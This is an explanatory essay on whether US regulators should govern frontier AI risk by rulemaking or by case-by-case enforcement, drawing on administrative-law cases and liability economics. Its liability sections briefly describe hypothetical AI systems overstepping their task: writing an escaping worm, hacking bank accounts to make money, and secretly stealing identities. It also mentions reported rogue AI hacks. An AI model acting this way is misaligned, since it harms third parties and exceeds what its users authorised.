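# Rulemaking or Case-by-Case Enforcement for Fast-Moving AI Risks

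## What is the difference between making rules and deciding cases?

Rulemaking and case-by-case enforcement are the two main ways a government agency turns a broad law into specific requirements for companies. In rulemaking, the agency writes general, binding requirements and publishes them before anyone has to comply. In case-by-case enforcement, it applies an existing law to one company at a time, and everyone else works out from the results what the law requires of them. Most agencies do some of both. Governments now face this choice for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the evidence on the choice comes from US administrative law, because US agencies have already had to make it for other new technologies.

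### Where an agency gets its power

A regulatory agency is a public body that supervises a field of activity. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines and medical devices. As Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, Congress lacks the expertise and resources to settle every detail, so it passes a statute that sets goals and limits and gives a specialised agency the power to decide the rest. An agency that goes beyond its statute acts unlawfully. This constrains AI regulation because the technology is used in many fields. In the paper's example, the telecommunications regulator might have authority over AI in phone networks but not in hospitals.

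The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and decide cases. Congress built the Act around a single division between rulemaking and adjudication. *Administrative Procedure Act*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains this division. Rulemaking regulates future conduct and resembles legislation. Adjudication determines past and present rights and liabilities, and it ends in an order to a named party. Case-by-case enforcement is slightly broader than agency adjudication because it also includes lawsuits the agency brings in court and settlements it reaches without a hearing.

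Suppose a government worries that an AI model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, and it wants developers to test for this before they release a model. It could impose that duty in several legal forms. One is a rule, and in 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed one that would have required developers to report the results of such tests.

### How an agency writes a rule

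The usual US procedure is called notice and comment, though the work begins well before the notice. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) lists reasons an agency may start on a rule, including new technologies or data, an accident, a lawsuit, a deadline from Congress or an instruction from the President. Members of the public can also petition for a rule, a right set out in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*. Commerce was acting on an October 2023 executive order from President Biden, which told it to collect information from companies developing powerful AI models.

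The agency drafts a proposal. If the draft is "significant" because of its economic effects or the policy issues it raises, the agency must estimate costs and benefits, consider alternatives, and send the draft to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. That office generally finishes its review within 90 days, according to the *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme.

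The agency then publishes a notice of its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, with its reasons, its main data and the legal authority for it. Commerce's proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Any company planning a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations in the next six months would have had to notify the department each quarter and then answer its questions within 30 days. Those questions would have covered the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge, gave the example of testing whether a model makes it easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons. The proposal would have required companies to report test results but not to run the tests. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies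 would meet the thresholds.

Anyone may then comment in writing. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but a separate executive order recommends at least 60 days. Agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days, and complex rules may get 180 or more. Commerce allowed 30. The agency must base its decision on the accumulated record, including the evidence and arguments in the comments, and may not simply count how many people are for and against. If the comments persuade it to make major changes, it may have to publish a new proposal for comment. Minor changes, or ones that follow logically from the original proposal, can go directly into the final rule.

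A significant rule returns to the White House for a second review. The agency then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, in which it answers the major criticisms. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for significant and major rules. Congress can disapprove it in that time, and companies can challenge it in court.

An agency can avoid most of this if it finds "good cause", such as an urgent threat to public safety. It can then issue an interim final rule that takes effect on publication, and take comments afterwards. Commerce did not do this. Its proposal also shows that a proposed rule counts for little until it becomes final, since the government has now repealed the executive order on which it rested, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes.

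### How an agency decides a case

The FTC is a fairly typical example of case-by-case enforcement. In a memo on its powers, the FTC (2025) describes rulemaking as a way to deal with common practices instead of relying only on actions against individual companies. Those actions begin with an investigation, which is usually confidential. In a consumer protection matter, the Commission can issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, testimony or written answers. If it then has "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, it may issue a complaint setting out the charges.

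The company can settle or fight the complaint. If it fights, FTC staff argue the case before an administrative law judge, an official who hears evidence inside the agency much as a trial judge would. The judge issues an initial decision. Either side can appeal to the full Commission, which issued the complaint, and the company can challenge a final order in a federal court of appeals. An order to stop a practice generally takes effect 60 days after the Commission serves it on the company. If the company then violates the order, the FTC has to go to federal district court to seek a civil penalty for each violation. The Commission can also skip the internal hearing and ask a court for an injunction.

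The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains two recent Supreme Court decisions on the constitutional limits of agency fines. In 2024, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that the SEC could not impose penalties for securities fraud through in-house hearings, because the accused had a right to a jury. In June 2026, it ruled eight to one that the Federal Communications Commission could keep issuing penalty orders, because a company need not pay until the government wins a new trial, where the company can have a jury. An agency that wants to make policy by fining AI companies should therefore expect to spend a lot of time in court.

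A decision about one company can shape the law for others, partly through its published reasoning. Sharma and Rozenshtein point out that agency decisions guide other firms even though agencies are less tightly bound by their own precedents than courts are. After the FTC wins a fully contested administrative case and declares a practice unfair or deceptive, it can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly do the same thing, but a settlement does not give it this power. The FTC typically proves knowledge by showing that it sent those companies a copy or summary of the decision.

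A state case against OpenAI shows the early stages in practice. In August 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By mid-November, about three months after announcing the investigation, he had sued. According to his office's summary in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

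California also wrote requirements in advance. It is one of three states, with New York and Illinois, that have enacted frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Yet the state's AI safety law did not cover the OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Agencies run the same risk as legislators when they write requirements in advance, because both have to guess what will go wrong.

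### Guidance and consent orders

Two common instruments fall between a rule and a decided case. One is guidance, an agency's published view of what the law means or how the agency intends to use its powers. Like a rule, it is addressed to everyone, but the Act exempts it from notice and comment, so an agency can issue it quickly. Guidance does not itself bind companies. If an agency published a list of biological-risk tests that it regarded as adequate, a developer that ignored the list would break no law merely by doing so, but it would know roughly what the agency was likely to argue in a later case.

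A consent order is a settlement with binding terms. At the FTC, the company accepts an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to challenge it in court. The Commission generally takes public comment on the agreement for 30 days before deciding whether to make it final. Consent orders arise from past conduct, but their terms can govern what a company does for years afterwards, so they somewhat resemble a rule for one firm. Competitors read them for guidance because they have nothing better, even though usually no court has decided whether the law required those terms.

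### Three distinctions that people run together

How general a requirement is, how early it is set and how precise it is are separate questions. Requirements with one of these features often have the others, so using "rulemaking" as shorthand for all three, and "enforcement" for their opposites, can hide the differences between them.

One difference is whom a requirement binds. The Act does not draw this line clearly, because its definition of a rule, in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers statements of "general or particular applicability and future effect". *Fundamental Concepts* (1947), a chapter of the Justice Department's manual on the Act, confirms that an agency is making a rule even when it sets future rates for a single named utility. ACUS (1973) backed a proposal to delete the words "or particular". It added that a requirement can count as general even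 if it applies to only one or a few parties, as long as others may join the class later. Commerce's reporting rule would count as general under that test whether it covered 15 companies or none, because it would apply to any firm that crossed the threshold.

Whether an agency makes a rule or decides a case is separate from whether it acts before or after the conduct or the harm. The Act classes licensing as adjudication, even though a licence comes before the conduct it permits, as when the FDA decides whether a particular drug may go on sale. Enforcement normally follows the conduct, but it need not wait for harm. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It can also ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law. Private plaintiffs must generally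 show a concrete injury, but Sharma and Rozenshtein note that agencies can act on a risk even when no one has been injured. An agency could therefore in principle move against a developer that was about to release an untested model, if it could persuade a court that existing law covered that conduct.

Requirements also differ in when their content is decided. Lawyers use "rule" in a narrower sense here, for a requirement that fixes in advance what people must do, such as a speed limit. A "standard", such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves much of that to be decided later by whoever applies it. The two meanings of "rule" cause confusion, because an agency can produce a standard through a full notice-and-comment rulemaking.

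The biological-weapons duty could take any of these forms; the wording is invented:

- **Detailed rule:** before releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer must run a listed set of tests with outside biologists, and must hold the model back if it scores above a stated limit.
- **Broad standard:** every developer must take reasonable care that its models do not materially help anyone to make a biological weapon.
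- **Licence condition:** Company A may release its new model once it has fixed the weaknesses that the regulator's reviewers found, and must test again after each major update.
- **Consent order:** Company B, accused of releasing a model without adequate tests, agrees to have an outside laboratory test every new model for ten years.

| Form of the duty | Whom it binds | When the government acts on a company | When the duty gets its content |
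|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | All developers above the threshold | Before release, through the ban on releasing a failing model | In advance, for everyone |
| Broad standard | All developers | Usually after suspect conduct, sometimes before harm | Largely later, case by case |
| Licence condition | Company A | Before release | At the review of that model |
| Consent order | Company B | After suspect conduct, with terms for future models | At the settlement |

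The licence sets requirements for a particular model, and does so early. The duty of care is general and applies from the day it becomes law, but a developer may not learn which tests are good enough until an agency or court has judged some developer's tests. The detailed rule would not cover a dangerous model trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, but the duty of care would. Licensing lets the regulator fit the tests to the model, but the regulator must review every model. The consent order specifies exactly what Company B must do, but Company C still has to guess what the law requires of it.

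### Why frontier AI makes the choice hard

Any regulator of a new technology faces some version of this problem. Frontier AI presents three difficulties at once, and they do not all favor the same approach.

AI capabilities change within months. Commerce expected to keep revising its technical thresholds, and it observed in 2024 that its threshold was above the level of all or virtually all models then in use. Even when nothing goes wrong, the normal route for revising a significant rule includes two 90-day White House reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait before the rule takes effect. These add up to 300 days, not counting drafting and reading comments. This delay is a reason to leave open what a duty requires, or at least to put the technical details somewhere easier to change.

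Some of the harms may be irreversible, which is a reason to act early. A penalty after a biological attack might deter other developers, but it cannot undo the attack. A broad standard helps prevent such harms only if companies take it seriously in advance or the agency is willing to enforce it over a risk, before any harm occurs.

Companies hold most of the important information about how they build, train and deploy their systems, and they usually treat it as a trade secret. Sharma and Rozenshtein see investigations as a way for the government to obtain this information, which favours proceeding case by case. But a regulator needs some information to choose the right company to investigate, and a reporting rule like the one Commerce proposed is one way to get it.

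## How free are US agencies to choose between them?

Since the U.S. Supreme Court's second decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* in 1947, US courts have left the choice between rules and cases almost entirely to the agency, if Congress has given it both powers and has not told it which to use. Later decisions have barely reduced that freedom, but several rulings since 2022 have made both routes harder to use.

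### The Chenery case

Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that controlled utilities in several states, and under a 1935 law it needed the SEC's approval to reorganise. While the SEC was considering successive plans, sixteen of the company's officers and directors bought about 7.5% of its preferred stock on the open market. Under the fourth plan, those shares would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. They hid nothing, and no statute, SEC rule or court decision forbade the purchases. The SEC still refused to approve the plan unless they gave up the shares for roughly what they had paid.

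In 1943 the Court threw out that order. The SEC had relied on principles it believed courts had established about the duties of company managers, but those principles did not support the order. A court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The SEC therefore reconsidered, and reached the same result for a different reason. The 1935 Act required a plan to be "fair and equitable", and managers who buy shares while steering a reorganisation have the motive and the means to shape it for their own gain. The SEC thought this was enough to justify its decision, without proof that these managers had done so.

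The managers replied that the SEC could at most write a rule for future reorganisations. This time the Court sided with the SEC. The agency had to decide the application before it under the statute, whether or not it had already written a rule. Justice Frank Murphy wrote that an agency may meet problems it could not reasonably have foreseen, or may know too little about a problem to adopt a firm rule, and that some problems are too specialised and varied for any general rule to cover. The choice of method therefore "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". Murphy also said that agencies should fill the gaps in a statute by rule "as much as possible", but courts have treated this as advice.

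The new principle applied to purchases the managers had already made. Murphy answered that the first case to apply any new principle has this effect, and that a court must weigh the unfairness against the harm of a result that defeats the statute. The managers lost an expected profit, which is milder than a retroactive fine.

Justice Robert Jackson, joined by Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissented. He mocked the Court for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem it had never met. This objection is not decisive, since the SEC did know a lot about utility reorganisations. His other complaint is harder to answer. Even in its second order, the SEC declined to announce a general standard because it said a fixed rule might work unfairly, so the managers of the next company still could not tell whether they were allowed to buy. Jackson called this a "power to decide without law".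 Case-by-case enforcement can build a body of law only if the agency states a principle that others can use.

Murphy's reasons apply well to frontier AI, because a regulator will often face risks that nobody foresaw. Jackson's objection also applies. If a regulator told one developer that its safety tests were inadequate but would not say what adequate tests looked like, the decision would do little to guide other developers.

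### The limits that later cases left

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which supervises union elections, tested the limits of this freedom. It had the power to write rules but had never used the notice-and-comment procedure. In 1966, in a case involving Excelsior Underwear, it announced that employers must hand over the names and addresses of eligible voters before an election, so that unions could contact them. It excused Excelsior and applied the requirement only to elections ordered or agreed to at least 30 days later, which made the requirement look very much like a rule.

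Another employer, Wyman-Gordon, refused to supply its list, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969). Four justices said the Excelsior requirement was invalid as a rule, but that Wyman-Gordon had to produce the list because the Board had ordered it individually to do so. Three thought the Board had acted properly in the Excelsior case, and two dissented. The Board therefore won by seven votes to two, even though six of the nine justices believed it had bypassed the required procedure. Justice John Harlan, dissenting, objected that an agency could now evade the Administrative Procedure Act whenever it liked.

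The decision still modestly limits agencies, which cannot use a case against one company to issue a command that automatically binds all the others. Suppose an AI regulator decided a case against Company A and announced that, from January, every developer must use outside experts to test for biological risks. Company B could ignore the announcement without breaking the law, but the regulator could then order Company B to run the tests for the same reasons. Ordering each company separately would be a serious burden in an industry of thousands of firms, but a much smaller one in frontier AI, where Commerce expected its proposed reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies.

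In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that the Board could announce new principles while deciding a case. The dispute was over whether buyers, the employees who purchase supplies for a company, had the right to unionise. Their duties varied so much between companies and industries that a general standard would have been of little use. The Court accepted that proceeding case by case could sometimes be an abuse of discretion. It also noted that the Board was not seeking fines or damages from anyone who had relied on its earlier position.

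Lower courts have seldom found such an abuse. In one well-known exception, *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), a federal appeals court set aside an FTC order against a car dealer over its treatment of repossessed vehicles. The court thought the order would change the law for the whole industry, so the FTC should have written a rule instead. An AI company could make the same argument but would probably lose.

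### Why courts rarely ask for a reason

The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill named this subject the "agency choice of policymaking form" in a 2004 article. Open Casebook, a collection of law-school materials, uses her phrase to introduce the main cases. Magill starts from the idea that each form has its own procedure, legal effect and court review, so an agency chooses all three when it chooses a form.

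| Form | What the agency must do first | Whom the result binds | What a court reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Publish a proposal, take comments and answer the main ones | Everyone the rule covers | Legal authority, reasons and record, often before anyone breaks the rule |
| In-house order | Issue a complaint and offer a hearing | The named company, with some weight as precedent | Legal authority, and whether substantial evidence supports the findings |
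| Lawsuit | File a complaint and prove the case | The named company, though a ruling may set precedent | Facts and law, which the court decides itself |
| Guidance | Usually just publish it | Nobody | Often nothing, until the agency acts on it |

Courts usually expect an agency to explain how it has used its discretion, but they rarely ask why it chose one of these forms over another. Magill finds this puzzling and rejects several possible justifications as implausible. Her explanation is that judges do not need to review the choice because they control its consequences. If they distrust a shortcut, they can give the result less legal force or examine it more closely. In *Wyman-Gordon*, for example, the four justices in the leading opinion upheld the Board's demand for the list but denied that the Excelsior decision bound anyone outside that case. In a rare exception, an appeals court told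 the SEC in 2025 to explain more fully why it had refused Coinbase's petition for crypto rules.

### When is "regulation by enforcement" lawful, and when is it wise?

Critics call it "regulation by enforcement" when an agency makes new policy by bringing cases when it could have written a rule. *Regulation by Enforcement* (Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, 2024) traces the practice to the end of the New Deal, the 1930s expansion of federal government. Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946 in response to that expansion, and the second *Chenery* decision followed the next year. The traditional defence is that agencies can build up law gradually, as common-law judges do, and so limit the damage from any one mistake.

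Agencies also have less respectable reasons to prefer lawsuits. Suing lets them avoid a cost-benefit analysis, which can expose a rule to challenge. In 2011 an appeals court struck down an SEC rule because the agency had assessed its costs and benefits badly. Filing a lawsuit may also immediately scare the defendant's competitors away from a practice, even if the agency later loses. In one of the article's examples, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew a proposed rule on trading platforms in 2020, after industry opposition. A year later it settled with one platform and, on the same day, published a staff interpretation that essentially restated the abandoned proposal.

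Brummer, Yadav and Zaring conclude that regulation by enforcement is generally lawful. The Administrative Procedure Act has no clause against evading it, and companies would struggle to prove that an agency sued to avoid writing a rule. But they consider it unsettled what happens when an agency brings a case deliberately to escape notice and comment. The Supreme Court did not decide this in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), which held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to bring a case. A court may also find an agency's decisions arbitrary if the agency treats similar companies very differently.

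They think the practice is unwise when an agency uses it as a first resort, waits years before objecting to a company's conduct, or creates a whole legal regime rather than filling a gap in the law. They also worry about agencies that pick defendants too small to fight back. They want agencies to act early in novel areas, yet to treat enforcement as a last resort. Guidance is probably the best way to reconcile these conflicting aims, since an agency can issue it quickly and then sue companies that ignore it.

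The article also warns that aggressive enforcement may provoke judges into cutting agencies' powers more generally. This is plausible but hard to show, because the main rulings since then rest on broad readings of statutes and the Constitution and constrain careful agencies as much as reckless ones.

### Rules have become easier to attack

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a federal plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. It applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance to show "clear congressional authorization" for it, not just a plausible reading of its statute. As Brummer, Yadav and Zaring observe, the Court had at that point used the doctrine only against rules and one rule-like order, a nationwide ban on evictions. This gives agencies a reason to bring cases instead of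 writing rules. If an agency used an old consumer protection statute to write a rule on when any company may release a frontier model, the rule would be an obvious target for a challenge under the doctrine. A case against one developer would be less exposed, although the developer could still raise the doctrine in its defence.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. The effect is most visible for rules, because one successful lawsuit can remove a requirement for a whole industry. Agencies can't avoid the problem by switching to cases, because *Chevron* had also protected legal interpretations they adopted in formal in-house cases.

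*Loper Bright* leaves room for agency judgement where Congress has clearly granted it, for instance by telling an agency to set "reasonable" requirements. A court then checks that the agency has stayed within the grant and reasoned properly. Judges decide whether an existing statute covers AI models at all, but an agency has much more discretion if Congress has told it to decide which safety tests are adequate.

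### In-house cases have become slower and weaker

An agency that avoids rulemaking by using its own hearings now faces different obstacles. Axon, a maker of police body cameras, argued that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional while fighting a merger case brought by the agency. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed companies to take such arguments to a federal district court without first going through the agency's hearing. A well-funded AI developer could therefore force an agency to defend a second case before it had decided anything about the developer's conduct.

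*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) matters more for the choice of method. It gave people accused of securities fraud the right to a jury when the SEC seeks penalties. The SEC had ordered a hedge fund manager to pay $300,000 after an in-house hearing. The Court reasoned that penalties meant to punish or deter were traditionally a matter for courts of law, and that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. A charge that a developer failed to take reasonable care resembles negligence, another common-law claim, so an AI regulator should assume that fines for it may need a jury too. *Jarkesy* does not settle whether the same applies to an order to stop releasing a model or a refusal to license one. The decision affected the FTC less than the SEC because the FTC already had to seek penalties in court. The 2021 *AMG Capital* ruling had separately limited the FTC's power to recover money for consumers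 there.

A dispute over Federal Communications Commission (FCC) penalties then tested how far *Jarkesy* extended. The FCC had imposed penalties without a jury of about $57 million on AT&T and $47 million on Verizon over their handling of customers' location data. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court upheld this process in June 2026 because the companies could still insist on a jury trial before paying.

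Congress could give an AI regulator the same process. The regulator could investigate a developer, publish a reasoned order explaining what the developer did wrong, and name a penalty. Other companies could learn from the order. But a developer that expected to do better with a jury could wait for the government to sue, and the regulator's findings would not bind the jury. The regulator could therefore still explain the law in individual cases, but it would lose much of its power to enforce that explanation on its own.

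### The president's control over both routes

Congress had allowed presidents to remove FTC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office" since it created the agency in 1914. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without alleging any of these, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the firing by six votes to three. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

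The ruling lets presidents remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately in *Trump v. Cook* the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Congress therefore probably could not use fixed terms to shield the heads of an ordinary AI commission from the White House. The ruling would change little for an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, which would answer to the president anyway.

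*Slaughter* affects both rules and cases, but policy made through cases is probably more vulnerable to a change of president. A new president's appointees can stop bringing a type of case almost immediately, and *Heckler* makes that decision very hard to challenge. They normally have to go through notice and comment again to repeal a final rule, and defend their reasons in court. One lasting advantage of cases is that new leaders cannot simply withdraw a court ruling the agency has already won on what the law means.

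### What Congress could settle

Under *Chenery*, an agency can choose between rulemaking and case-by-case enforcement only if its statute allows both. *Court Should Reexamine Chenery II* (2023), an article critical of the doctrine, points out that the Environmental Protection Agency can set pollution standards only by rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears workplace safety cases, can impose sanctions only through orders in individual cases.

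Congress could divide the work in a similar way for frontier AI. It could require the regulator to issue rules, by a fixed deadline, on which developers the law covers and what they must report, and let it decide through individual orders whether a particular model's tests are adequate. Congress could also require the first developer that violates a new standard to comply without paying a penalty, and require the regulator to state a principle in each decision. That would answer much of Jackson's objection while keeping the flexibility Murphy wanted. Clear language about AI would greatly weaken a major questions challenge, and an express grant of discretion would give the regulator more latitude under *Loper Bright*.

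Congress cannot remove a jury right that the Constitution guarantees, and it can no longer rely on commissioners protected from removal to keep enforcement steady from one president to the next. But it could let state attorneys general sue under the federal law, as it already does for children's online privacy, so that cases could continue when the federal agency stopped bringing them.

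## When is it better to act before harm than after it?

It is better for governments to act before harm when a company could cause far more damage than it could pay for, or when victims would struggle to sue. Waiting is better when cases are rare, any detailed requirement would soon be out of date, and companies understand the danger much better than officials do. Frontier AI fits both descriptions, so the answer depends on the type of harm. For example, lawsuits can deal reasonably well with a hacked bank account, but not with a pandemic.

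### When a rule repays the cost of writing it

The legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared what each kind of law costs to create and to use. A rule typically costs more to create, because officials have to work out in advance what it should require. A standard such as "reasonable care" is cheap to write, but companies then spend more working out what it means for their plans, and a court or agency spends more applying it to what they did. In a simple version of this comparison, the rule costs less overall if:

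cases per year × years before the rule goes out of date × saving per case > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a detailed rule on testing for biological risks would cost $20 million more to write than a bare duty of care, but would save $1 million per case (these numbers are invented). With ten cases a year, the rule must last more than two years to be worth writing. With three cases a year, it must last almost seven. If AI progress made the rule obsolete after one year, it would be worth writing only if there were more than twenty cases in that year.

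A "case" here should mean any occasion when someone has to work out what the law requires, and most of those never reach a court. A rule that covers few companies can therefore still be worth writing. The Commerce Department expected its reporting rule for frontier AI to cover at most 15 companies. If 15 developers each prepared four releases a year, there would be 60 such occasions a year. Even if the rule saved only $200,000 each time, it would pay for itself in 20 months.

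Precedent weakens the case for a rule. Once an agency has decided one case and stated a principle that other companies can use, a rule on the same point would save them much less.

Kaplow's second point is that companies are more likely to do what a rule requires when they can cheaply find out what it means for their plans. For dangerous technologies, this effect on behaviour probably matters more than legal fees. If there were ten cases a year and the biological-testing rule also prevented an average of $15 million of harm a year, it would pay for itself in under ten months.

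Kaplow also separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. The common complaint that rules cover too much or too little applies mainly to simple rules, such as a threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials could also account for a model's capabilities by writing a more complicated rule in advance, though it would cost more to write and follow.

### When the threat of paying is enough

Kaplow's framework covers the cost of giving a law its content. A separate body of work, mostly by the economist Steven Shavell, covers whether the threat of paying for harm makes companies careful enough. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compared safety regulation with liability, which lets victims sue for damages. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer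 might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Agency enforcement falls somewhere between acting before harm and acting after it. A fine after an accident works much like damages, and a company that cannot pay damages cannot pay a fine either. But an agency can act when no victim sues, and sometimes before anyone is hurt.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three factors into a formal model. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. The best level of care for society minimises the total of

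x + p(x) × h

A company with assets y, whose chance of facing a lawsuit after an accident is q, instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

A company that might not be sued, or that could not pay in full for the harm it causes, behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is.

Suppose a company could spend $5 million on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. That reduction is worth $10 million to society, so the company should take the precaution. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose, the reduction is worth only $2 million to it. It will rationally skip the precaution, even if it is certain that a court would hold it responsible. The precaution would be worth its cost to the company only if it had at least $50 billion to lose, or $100 billion if the chance of a lawsuit were only 50%.

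Limited assets also affect whether a company goes ahead with a risky project at all. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility could never pay more than it has. An AI developer might release a model for the same reason. A few of the largest technology companies could perhaps survive a $100 billion judgment, but none could pay for a pandemic that cost the world trillions.

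Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. As a result, safer companies take too much care and more dangerous ones take too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability when companies are similar, or when they could pay for only a small part of the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Using both is best in many other situations. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. If liability becomes weak enough, though, adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

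### How frontier AI scores on the other three factors

Developers know far more than officials about how their models behave, which favours liability. But a government may know more about other parts of the risk, such as how terrorists try to obtain pathogens. Shavell extends his model to a case in which the regulator has information that companies lack about one part of the risk. If companies underestimate that part, a regulatory standard can correct their mistake, but under liability they would still act on it.

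Liability also gives the most freedom to the companies most confident in their models' safety. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the companies keenest to release models may be the ones that most overestimate how safe they are. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize. A common minimum requirement protects against this because it does not depend on each company's judgment of its own models.

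Many of those who cause harm could escape lawsuits. Someone whose bank password was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Several companies may have handled the model between its developer and the criminal. If the harm is spread thinly over many people, none of them may have enough reason to sue, and interference in an election may not count as an injury. Regulation looks much better on this factor, though an agency with good investigative powers could overcome part of this problem case by case.

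It is less clear which approach costs less to administer. Courts spend money on liability mainly when something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. That is a serious objection to regulating millions of small businesses but a much weaker one to regulating a handful of frontier developers, particularly since litigating why an AI model misbehaved could be extremely expensive.

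### The argument over AI liability

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an influential case for acting before harm occurs. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that capabilities spread quickly. All three arguments concern how hard it is to correct a mistake after release. For instance, if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a court order cannot bring back the copies. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences.

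Anderljung then worked with Matthew van der Merwe and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan on what the courts could do in the meantime. Tort law, the body of law that lets injured people sue, already covers AI developers. It imposes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, and breaking that duty is negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three situations in which a developer could plausibly be liable today:

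- During testing, a model writes a computer worm that escapes and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A company releases a model without proper safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm.

The third situation is the least certain. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else's crime was unforeseeable, and states differ considerably on whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

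Tort law has advantages over regulation. A court can judge whether developers took reasonable care, given what they knew at the time, even if no one has kept a rulebook up to date. Companies may also find it harder to influence many courts than one agency. Obeying a regulation usually doesn't guarantee that a company will win in court, so the threat of a lawsuit can encourage it to do more than the regulation requires.

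But tort law may also develop too slowly for AI. Years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then and create no precedent. Fear of lawsuits may also discourage developers from investigating a danger, because a written record of it could help a plaintiff later. Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that regulation is probably better if a government can have only one, and that tort law should fill gaps before regulation arrives and support it afterwards.

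In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that AI governance should rely mainly on liability. Weil's main argument is that legislators have to settle how dangerous AI is before they can decide how strict a rule should be, and experts deeply disagree about the danger. Liability avoids this problem because companies pay for the harm that actually happens, so they pay little if AI turns out to be safe.

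Weil also thinks negligence is too narrow. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worthwhile or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether a developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all. Weil instead proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that partly adopts this approach. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if neither the user nor any company that had modified the model could have foreseen this.

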